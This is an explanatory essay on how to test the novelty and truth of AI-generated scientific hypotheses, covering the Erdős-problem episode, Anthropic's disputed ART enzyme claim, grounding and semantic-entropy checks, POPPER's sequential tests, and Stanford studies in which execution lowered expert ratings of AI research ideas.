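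1. **Structural alignment.** Many proposals take a solution from one field and apply it to a problem in another. This gate checks that the two problems have matching structures. For instance, a method for containing epidemics could help with congestion in a computer network only if congestion spreads from one machine to the next as an infection does.
2. **Nearest prior work.** This gate compares the hypothesis with the most similar earlier work.
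3. **Falsification.** The proposal must include a plan for a test that could show it to be wrong.

For 12 unsolved obstacles in machine learning and computer science, the study generated hypotheses in three ways: with the gates, a literature search, and a single request to the model. The average ratings were as follows.

| Rating | NOVA-Test | Literature search | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|
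| Novelty | 3.88 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| Technical specificity | 4.54 | 3.00 | 3.21 |
| Falsifiability | 4.79 | 4.21 | 4.46 |

These differences in favour of NOVA-Test were statistically significant. The only planned comparison without a significant difference was on feasibility, where NOVA-Test had no clear advantage over literature search. In a separate audit against 488 earlier works, 10 of the 12 NOVA-Test hypotheses were "plausibly novel", compared with 3 of the 12 from literature search. If the two methods were equally good at producing such hypotheses, a gap at least this large in NOVA-Test's favour would occur by chance about six times in a thousand.

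Literature search produced the lowest novelty ratings of the three, perhaps because a model that has just read some papers tends to propose small extensions of them. Giving a model papers to read is different from checking its output against them afterwards.

The gains come partly from the procedure's design. A procedure that requires a falsification plan should score well on falsifiability, and one that rejects close matches to earlier work should do well when someone else searches for them. The audit was also fairly shallow, covering about 40 earlier works per obstacle, so "plausibly novel" is the right label. None of these ratings measures whether the hypotheses are true.

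### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and records which are open. In October 2025, the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney reported that, after thousands of queries to OpenAI's model GPT-5, they had found solutions to ten problems the site listed as open and partial progress on eleven more.

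GPT-5 found papers by human mathematicians that solved ten Erdős problems listed as "open" on Thomas Bloom's website. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, agreed that the solutions all came from the literature. He still thought finding them was an important advance, because searching the mathematical literature is so hard.

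The facts of this episode are no longer in dispute. The proofs and the papers were real, and only the claim of novelty was false. It came from treating one person's list as a search of the literature. The wording changed slightly, from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", as the news passed from the people who did the work to an executive. GPT-5 had done what a novelty search is supposed to do, and had done it better than the site's readers had in years.

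AI systems have found new proofs for some Erdős problems. The mathematician Terence Tao and others keep a public list of AI contributions to the problems, with separate categories for proofs that appear to be new, proofs of results that someone later found in print, and literature searches.

### The enzyme system

A claim that Anthropic made about biology a year later is harder to settle. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which the company published on 23 September 2026, reports that Claude models made the discovery with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. The system occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It has three parts: a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA; a partner gene beside it; and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those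 of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. But Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

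Recul describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours gathering more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picking out 3,500 candidate systems and writing reports on 20 of them. One agent noticed repeats in the DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It then compared the system with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing the system to human reviewers as new, according to 张 (2026) in *人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

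A search like this covers databases and publications, but the challenge came from unpublished work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), a blog post that draws on New York Times reporting, describes how Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre first came across them in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. It had also used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with Claude in the process. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic might have used this information to train later models.

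Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them. According to Recul, Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he has stopped using Claude.

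Anthropic's reply supports the claim that ART was new to the literature, and neither Mestre nor the other critics are reported to have named an earlier publication that describes it. But the reply doesn't support the stronger claim that Claude was the first to notice the repeats. If Mestre's account is right, that claim is false, even if Claude found the repeats independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems", but knowing about the enzymes doesn't necessarily mean knowing about the repeats.

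Whether ART was new to the model is a separate question. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that it was. The agents' transcripts show that Claude identified the system by examining the DNA and recognising the repeats. The researchers also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA in general. This is what one would expect if Claude worked out the pattern from the DNA, but it doesn't rule out that something in the training data made this enzyme look worth examining.

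A better test would be to give the same DNA to a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared anything. If that model also picked out the repeats, a leak would not be needed to explain the discovery. A failure would mean little, because an older model is also weaker. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show when the team knew about the repeats, but not what the model had learned.

Other critics objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who found the system first. In a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic's laboratory showed that the repeats give rise to distinct short RNA molecules when a phage infects bacteria, but not that the enzyme is active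 or that the system edits anything. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed the work for Anthropic, called it "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

Anthropic posted the report to the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October 2026. As of mid-October, Mestre's work was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't compare the two findings. No public evidence established who noticed the repeats first or whether his conversations with Claude played any part.

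### In defence of rediscovery

Bubeck's defence of the Erdős results was good. To a mathematician who needs the answer to a problem, a proof from 1961 is as useful as a new one. The older proof also has a possible advantage, since other people may already have checked it. Scientists have also overlooked important work for long periods. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900. A program that brought the paper to their attention in 1870 would have been very useful without adding anything new to the literature.

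If a system rediscovers a known result without having had access to it, this is some evidence that its methods work, and perhaps that its untested proposals deserve attention.

Both benefits depend on accurately labeling ideas as new or already known. A laboratory that mistakes an old result for a new one may pay to repeat an experiment, and the people who did the original work lose credit. Developers may overestimate what their system can do when it presents known results as new, as AI systems for materials science have done with known compounds. Readers can also count the same evidence twice. If a model has learned a 1990 finding and presents it as its own inference from other data, someone who knows the 1990 paper may think that two independent lines of reasoning agree.

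Accurate labels are easy to write. If the idea came from a paper, the system can cite it. If a search found nothing, the system can call the idea "not found" rather than "new" and list the databases, search terms, languages and date of the search. For ART, the label would have read "no published description found as of September 2026". Mestre could have accepted that and still claimed to have seen the repeats first.

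## Can the literature and hidden results test a hypothesis?

The label "not found" applies only to the conjecture. The facts behind it should already be published, so a reader or a program can search for them.

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a program called KnowHD that does this for biomedical hypotheses. It takes a hypothesis together with the model's stated reasons for it and works in four steps:

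1. A language model splits the text into single claims.
2. For each claim, a keyword search picks the most relevant entries from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. KnowHD can also look up the claim's genes, drugs and diseases in a knowledge graph, a large table of relations that software has extracted from papers.
3. A language model judges whether this material fully supports the claim.
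4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The result is the hypothesis's groundedness.

The sirolimus proposal had six lines. A check like this should find support for the first two, that sirolimus inhibits mTORC1 and that STARD10 transfers lipids. It should find none for the fabricated line, that STARD10 inhibits mTORC1. But it would also find none for the conjecture or the predictions, because nobody has tested them. The proposal would score 2 out of 6, or 33%. If the model added twelve textbook facts about the liver and kept the fabrication, the score would rise to 14 out of 18, or 78%.

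An average is therefore a poor way to judge speculation. It would be better to exempt the conjecture and require support for every statement the proposal presents as fact, since one fabricated step can invalidate an argument even if its other statements are true.

Missing support doesn't prove that a model invented a claim either. When GPT-4o-mini wrote hypotheses about chemicals and genes from memory, the knowledge graph supported 45% of its claims, PubMed supported 67% of the same claims, and the two together supported 74%. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, concede that Google's system relies on open-access papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls and rarely encounters negative results. It can also repeat published errors. Still, giving Co-Scientist's reviewing agent access to search tools stopped the system from producing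 hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

### Are well-grounded hypotheses more often true?

To test hypotheses against known answers, Xiong and colleagues built TruthHypo from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph of biomedical relations. They treated relations from papers published before 2023 as known and relations from papers published from 2024 on as the hidden answers. They kept a hidden relation only if more than one paper reported it and none of the pre-2023 papers linked the same two items. They also added pairs with no recorded relation, to catch models that predict links indiscriminately.

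This gave 2,024 questions. Each named two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model had to propose whether one raises the other, lowers it or has no relation to it. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The models answered either from memory alone or with help from older papers, the older part of the knowledge graph, or both.

| Model | Memory only | With knowledge graph | With papers | With both |
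|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 44% | 45% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52% | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 62% | 61% | 67% |

All four models are now old, so the levels matter less than the pattern. Extra material helped the strongest model and confused the weakest.

GPT-4o-mini was more often correct when its reasons were well grounded. With both kinds of help, it correctly answered 61% of all the questions about chemicals and genes, and 73% of those where its reasons scored above 80% for groundedness. This may be partly because well-studied genes have more papers to support any claim about them and are probably easier to guess about.

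Using the score to choose hypotheses helped only a little. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five answers to each question and kept the best-grounded one. This raised accuracy from 60% to 63% when the model had both kinds of help. When it answered from memory, choosing the most common answer was more accurate (62%) than choosing the best-grounded one (60%).

They also tried the score on free-form hypotheses, which have no answer key. Two experts saw 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and 59% of the time they chose the well-grounded one as more likely to be true. The published p-value of 0.027 matches a calculation that treats these as 108 independent choices. But both experts judged the same pairs and usually agreed, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The experts were also judging only plausibility, and nobody tested the hypotheses by experiment.

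### Asking the same question again

If no library is at hand, the model's own answers give some information. Farquhar and colleagues ask a model the same question several times and sort the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then compute the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model is asked for the target of sotorasib ten times and answers with the G12C form of KRAS seven times and the G12D form three times. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. If all ten answers agreed, H would be 0. The four answers about STARD10 all differed in meaning, so their H is ln 4, or 1.39. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by the logarithm of the number of answers, so the score runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the sotorasib answers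 score 0.27 and the STARD10 answers score 1.

This is the simple version, which only counts answers. The main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a cruder measure that treats every difference in wording as disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cautions that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities a good deal, so a single score deserves limited trust.

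Semantic entropy suits questions that have one right answer. For example, the drug sotorasib has a known target, so a model that names a different one on each try is evidently confabulating. But if a researcher asks ten times for a new treatment for fatty liver, ten different ideas would be a good result, even though the entropy is high. Low entropy may mean only that the model keeps repeating one idea, perhaps the one most common in its training data.

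The method can still help with a speculative proposal if someone applies it to the factual claims and inferences and lets only the conjecture vary. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues extract each factual claim, have a model write questions that the claim would answer, and put those questions to the original model several times. For the sirolimus proposal, one such question would be "What does STARD10 do?" The inferences should be stable too. For example, the model should say every time that if STARD10 restrains mTORC1, removing STARD10 makes mTORC1 more active.

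Repetition can't expose consistent errors, whether the model learned them in training or keeps retrieving the same mistaken paper.

### Testing the consequences on existing data

The methods so far check the basis of a hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests the hypothesis itself, using data other people have already collected. One agent predicts something the data should show if the hypothesis is true. Another writes and runs the analysis, which yields a p-value, the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. The agents keep designing and running new tests until the evidence is strong enough or they reach a limit.

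Running many tests is risky, because one of them may succeed by luck. Someone who runs five independent tests of a false hypothesis, and accepts it if any p-value is below 0.05, will accept it about 23% of the time. POPPER avoids this by turning each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p, so a small p-value gives a large e-value and a useless test gives 0.5. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest rate of false acceptance that the user will tolerate. For a rate of 10%, the product must reach 10.

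The limit holds because, if there is no effect, each e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier tests showed, so their product also averages at most 1. The product is never negative, so it can reach 10 at most one time in ten. If it did so more often, those cases alone would push the average above 1. POPPER can therefore stop after any test without breaking the limit.

Huang and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system.

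| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do common variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's activity? | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with immune traits linked to interleukin-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

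The published p-values and products fit κ = 0.5, with the third test counted as p = 1. The product passes 10 at the fourth test, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

To measure false acceptances, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, which destroys any real relationship between them. POPPER then accepted between 8% and 10% of hypotheses on three sets of problems, close to its 10% limit. On the real data, it accepted 58–64% of the hypotheses that earlier research supported. Nine computational biologists did about as well on one of the sets, but took almost ten times as long.

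The weak point is the step from the hypothesis to its consequence. The 10% limit holds only if a test would find nothing when the hypothesis is false, which isn't true of the second test in the table. Immune cells called T cells produce both ZAP70 and interleukin-2, so both will be more active in tissues with many T cells, whether or not one regulates the other. A language model screens out tests that don't bear on the hypothesis, and removing this screen raised false acceptances on the interleukin-2 problems from 8% to 34%. But the screen evidently didn't exclude the tissue test, and shuffled data can't reveal the problem, because shuffling also destroys misleading correlations. POPPER's error rate on false hypotheses tested on real data is therefore probably higher than the measured one.

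The choice of model matters too. With the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The researchers attributed 36% of failures to misread p-values, 28% to ineffective tests and less than 1% to hallucination.

POPPER is designed to refute the claim that there is no effect, whereas Popper recommended trying to refute the hypothesis itself. A test that finds nothing only halves the product, so the system can fail to accept a hypothesis but never rejects one.

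A system that accepts 60% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones would accept 12 true and 98 false hypotheses from the earlier pool of 1,000, of which 2% were true.

### The gene-transfer test

Existing data can't settle every question, and a new experiment may take years. A faster test is to ask an AI system about a result that researchers have already obtained but not published. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) did this with Co-Scientist in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*.

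The question concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria in phage-like particles and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. As The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains, cf-PICIs encode the head of such a particle but not its tail. A particle normally needs a tail to get its DNA into a bacterium, and a given tail fits only some bacteria. Yet researchers had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered that this happens because the heads attach to tails from many different phages.

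The team asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages, which matched the unpublished finding. Penadés told the BBC that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer and that Google said it did not.

The result appears to have stayed secret, but much of the idea had already been published. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the same team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements take tails from phages, and that Co-Scientist had received it. At that time the researchers thought the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the heads could also pick up tails outside the cell, which explained how the elements reached other species. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits,"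 and credited the system with putting them together.

Other accounts describe the input differently. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the models received the research question and the introduction and reference list from the team's study. In their 2026 paper on the system, Gottweis and colleagues refer to "minimal background information" and still call the result independent.

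Penadés's description seems fair. Combining published pieces, as Swanson did with fish oil, can be valuable. But if a system's source material includes the finding that these elements steal tails, proposing that they steal tails from many phages is a much shorter step than "independently recapitulated" suggests. A simple way to measure how much the 2023 paper mattered would be to rerun the system many times, with and without the paper, and count how often the tail hypothesis comes first. The team did compare Co-Scientist with other language models, which helps show whether the answer was obvious from the material. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing in London, told Horizons that the study was so resource-intensive that scientists would need to work with Google to repeat it.

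Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the researchers' decade is also misleading. The researchers spent those years discovering the elements, finding the puzzle and doing the experiments that established the answer. Co-Scientist was given a well-posed question and proposed an answer, which nobody would have known was right without the experiments.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, a research system from Edison Scientific, passed a different kind of hidden test by reaching the same conclusion as human researchers whose manuscript was unpublished at the time. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, gave the system measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice whose bodies had been cooled. It concluded that cooling mainly changed nucleotide metabolism, the processes that make and recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

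A leak is unlikely to explain this match, but Kosmos had an easier task than Co-Scientist in one respect. Kosmos had the data that contained the answer, while Co-Scientist had to propose a mechanism without seeing the experiments. The match shows that Kosmos can find the main pattern in a dataset as specialists would. It is weaker evidence that Kosmos can propose something true that the data don't already show. An audit also found that about a fifth of the statements in Kosmos's reports were inaccurate.

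Kosmos also reproduced findings that were already in preprints, though it did not open those preprints during its runs. This is a weaker safeguard than keeping the findings unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on the preprints.

### From BrainBench to newer tests

One match can't show how often a system is right. Researchers tried to measure this for neuroscience with a test called BrainBench. They took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and made a second version of each with a changed result. The test-taker had to pick the real one. For language models, the researchers calculated how surprising each version was to the model and counted the less surprising one as its choice. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that the models averaged about 81% correct and the experts about 63%. The models were also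 right more often when the gap in surprise was larger, so the gap could serve as a measure of confidence.

These models are long out of date, but the experiment still helps show what such tests measure. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards, and these also did very well on BrainBench. Picking the likelier of two results apparently depends on statistical patterns in a field's papers, which a program can learn without reading as people do. It is also much easier than proposing a hypothesis, because someone else has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

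*SciPredict*, a newer test, covers physics, biology and chemistry. Experts describe an experiment's set-up, conditions and measurements, and a model must predict the outcome. The experiments come from papers that appeared after March 2025, so they were not in the training data of the models that were current when the test was built.

This protection is temporary. Developers train each new model on newer papers, so a model released in late 2026 may well have been trained on the studies in *SciPredict*, and almost certainly on many of those behind TruthHypo and BrainBench. Its score would then reflect memory as well as prediction. Suppose a model can predict half of a set of results but was trained on a fifth of them. It will get that fifth right, plus half of the rest, and score 60%.

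### How answers leak

A paper's publication date is only a rough guide to when its result became available, because the result may have appeared earlier in a preprint, conference talk, thesis or patent application. A system with web access can also find the answer during the test. Mestre worried that information about the enzyme system could reach a model another way, through later training on researchers' private conversations with it.

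The wording of the question can also leak part of the answer. Someone who knows the result will find it hard to write a neutral background page, and may mention just the facts that turned out to matter. According to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the researchers designed the cf-PICI question themselves, on a topic they had been considering for more than ten years. It would be safer to have a colleague who doesn't know the result write the question, or to use the team's notes from before the discovery.

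Researchers can test for training leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on results published just before and just after its training cutoff. A sharp drop after the cutoff suggests that the model had memorized the earlier results. Researchers can also reverse a background detail so that a different answer becomes correct, then check whether the model still gives the published one.

### Testing only on successes

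Nearly all hidden results used as tests are successes, and preventing leaks would not fix this problem. Penadés and Costa chose a question they had already answered. Laboratories also have many ideas that looked good and failed, but they rarely offer them as tests.

A test made only of successes measures how often a system finds a true answer when there is one, but not how many false answers it proposes. Suppose a system writes five hypotheses for each of 100 hidden results and includes the right one 40 times. It has found 40% of the answers, but if the other 460 hypotheses are false, only 8% of its hypotheses are true, and a laboratory with a new question would have no answer key to pick them out. Some of the 460 might also be true, because a hypothesis can differ from the hidden result without being wrong. Gottweis and colleagues examined Co-Scientist's five highest-ranked hypotheses about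 cf-PICIs and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

Published papers have the same bias, so tests like BrainBench inherit it. A model can do well on them partly by predicting that treatments work. TruthHypo reduces this problem, since "no relation" is the labeled answer to a third of its questions. But that label means only that nobody has recorded a relation, so some of the answers marked wrong on these questions may be right.

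Registered reports would be a better source because journals agree to publish these studies before anyone knows the results, so failures appear in print too. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. A model that has learned from journals to expect success would be wrong about more than half of the registered reports. Researchers could also collect a model's predictions after a study is planned but before it has any results to leak.

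## Can human experts pick out the ideas that will work?

A laboratory can't check new proposals against known answers, so it usually asks experts which ones look promising. Testing the experts' judgment requires carrying out ideas regardless of how the experts rated them, which takes a lot of time and money. A group at Stanford University did this in two linked studies. In the first, experts rated research ideas from people and from a language model. In the second, other researchers carried out some of those ideas.

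### Before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, studied ideas in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to instruct a language model so that it answers better. Forty-nine NLP researchers each wrote one idea for $300 and the chance of a bonus. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time. For each of seven topics, it wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs.

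To hide which proposals came from AI, Si and colleagues had them all follow the same template and used a language model to rewrite them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to pick out the AI ideas were right half the time, the same as guessing. Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but chance could explain both differences. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

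In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea on a topic they knew. Twenty-four got an AI idea and 19 a human one, without knowing which. They had three months to carry out the idea, spent an average of 103 hours on it, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

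| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Si and colleagues call this fall in scores the ideation–execution gap. It was significantly larger for AI ideas than for human ones on all four measures.

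The human ideas also finished ahead on all four, but when each idea's scores were averaged into one, none of these final differences was significant. This is compatible with the difference in drops, which also includes the AI ideas' initial lead. For effectiveness, the AI ideas dropped 1.83 points more than the human ideas, going from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 points behind. The study therefore gives good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it leaves open whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

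Si and colleagues also ran a test that counted all 181 reviews separately, in which the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But each project had four or five reviews of the same experiment, so the reviews are not independent evidence about the ideas.

Luck probably accounts for part of the gap. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to fall when someone else rates the same thing. The 24 AI ideas in the second study started with an average effectiveness score of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average of 5.10. If both groups had started from the averages in the first study, their drops in effectiveness would differ by about 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

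### What the reviewers had overlooked

Many of the early reviewers had assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The later reviewers could look at the results and found, for example, that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not do much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with established methods and heavy computing requirements, and questioned whether a method would work elsewhere. Early reviewers had hardly ever mentioned these problems.

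A careful reader could have caught some problems without running the experiments. One AI proposal planned to use a dataset that doesn't exist, which is confabulation in the sense used here. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed.

The AI ideas also proposed more than a three-month project could deliver. Six of them called for people to rate a language model's outputs, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. No human idea needed this change. One of the six AI ideas had earned much of its early excitement score from a planned study with native speakers. Leaving out the six projects didn't alter the main result.

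The AI ideas also lost a point for novelty, which is odd because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps reviewers can more easily see how closely a method resembles existing ones when they have a full paper and its code. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study likewise found many borrowed ideas when they were told to look for the source.

The way Si and colleagues selected the AI ideas may have widened the gap too. They chose a ranking model that was good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones, and used it to pick the best of about 200 candidates per topic. This is a good way to find ideas that reviewers will like, but the human ideas did not go through a similar selection.

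The early scores gave little sign that experts could tell which AI ideas were best, which they might have been able to do even if they overrated the AI ideas as a group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. For excitement, the correlation among the AI ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that had most excited reviewers tended to get lower excitement scores than the others afterwards. But with only 24 ideas, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. The results suggest that early scores don't strongly predict later ones, but they don't rule out a weak link.

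### Rating the same idea twice

Experts often disagree about which ideas are best. In the first Stanford study, Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time.

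Experts may also disagree with their own earlier opinions. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one was a human idea from a recent paper in the researcher's own field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated. They gave each idea nine scores, for a total of 7,938 ratings. The main result depends on only 126 of these, the overall scores for the repeated idea.

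Test–retest reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the thing measured hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues calculated it as an intraclass correlation, which is roughly

reliability = real variation / (real variation + error)

A value of 1 means every second score matches the first, and 0 means the first score carries no information about the second. For overall quality the value was 0.59, with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.76, so roughly 40% of the variation in the scores was noise. The second score was 0.44 points higher on average, which could be chance. Individual scores moved a lot but in both directions, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for this result.

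The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points on a 0–10 scale. The difference between two ratings includes the error from both, so a score has to change by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before one can be confident that the expert's opinion has changed.

Errors of this size often put ideas in the wrong order. Suppose an expert's ratings, averaged over many occasions, would be 7 for one idea and 6 for another. If the expert rates each idea only once, the worse idea will come out ahead about one time in three. Averaging the ratings of five such experts reduces this to about one time in six, if their errors are independent. A panel can therefore separate the top of a long list from the bottom fairly well, but its ordering of the top few ideas is unreliable.

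Noisy ratings can also make an AI system seem to improve. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI judge to match the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they adjusted for the change in each researcher's score for the repeated idea. That adjustment relies on only one noisy rating change per person, so the selection may or may not have improved.

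Unreliable scores can still be useful. A score with a reliability of 0.59 can correlate at up to 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) with how well an idea turns out. But the Stanford reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so noise may explain much of why their early scores predicted so little. They may also have been judging the ideas by the wrong criteria.

### Choosing between two ideas

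Experts can struggle even with a simpler task than scoring, which is choosing the better of two ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas from published NLP papers and asked 25 researchers which idea in each pair had worked better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each of five topics, and most had published on their topic. The majority vote was right for 22 of 45 pairs, or 49%. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were in, raised the figure to 60%. A language model trained on thousands of earlier results got 64%.

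Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts sided with the majority 75% of the time, little more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. With 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

Results from other sciences are somewhat more encouraging, because experts had some sense of which outcomes they could predict. In *SciPredict*, a test built on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts predicted only about 20% of the outcomes correctly. But they were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable, so asking experts how sure they are is worthwhile. The predictable outcomes were the ones that followed from established principles, however, so experts are probably least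 reliable on the most novel hypotheses.

### How far the Stanford result goes

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and the size of the gap may be quite different for current models. The studies also covered only one kind of research in one field, where experiments are cheap and a new method often brings only a small gain. The human ideas weren't the experts' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

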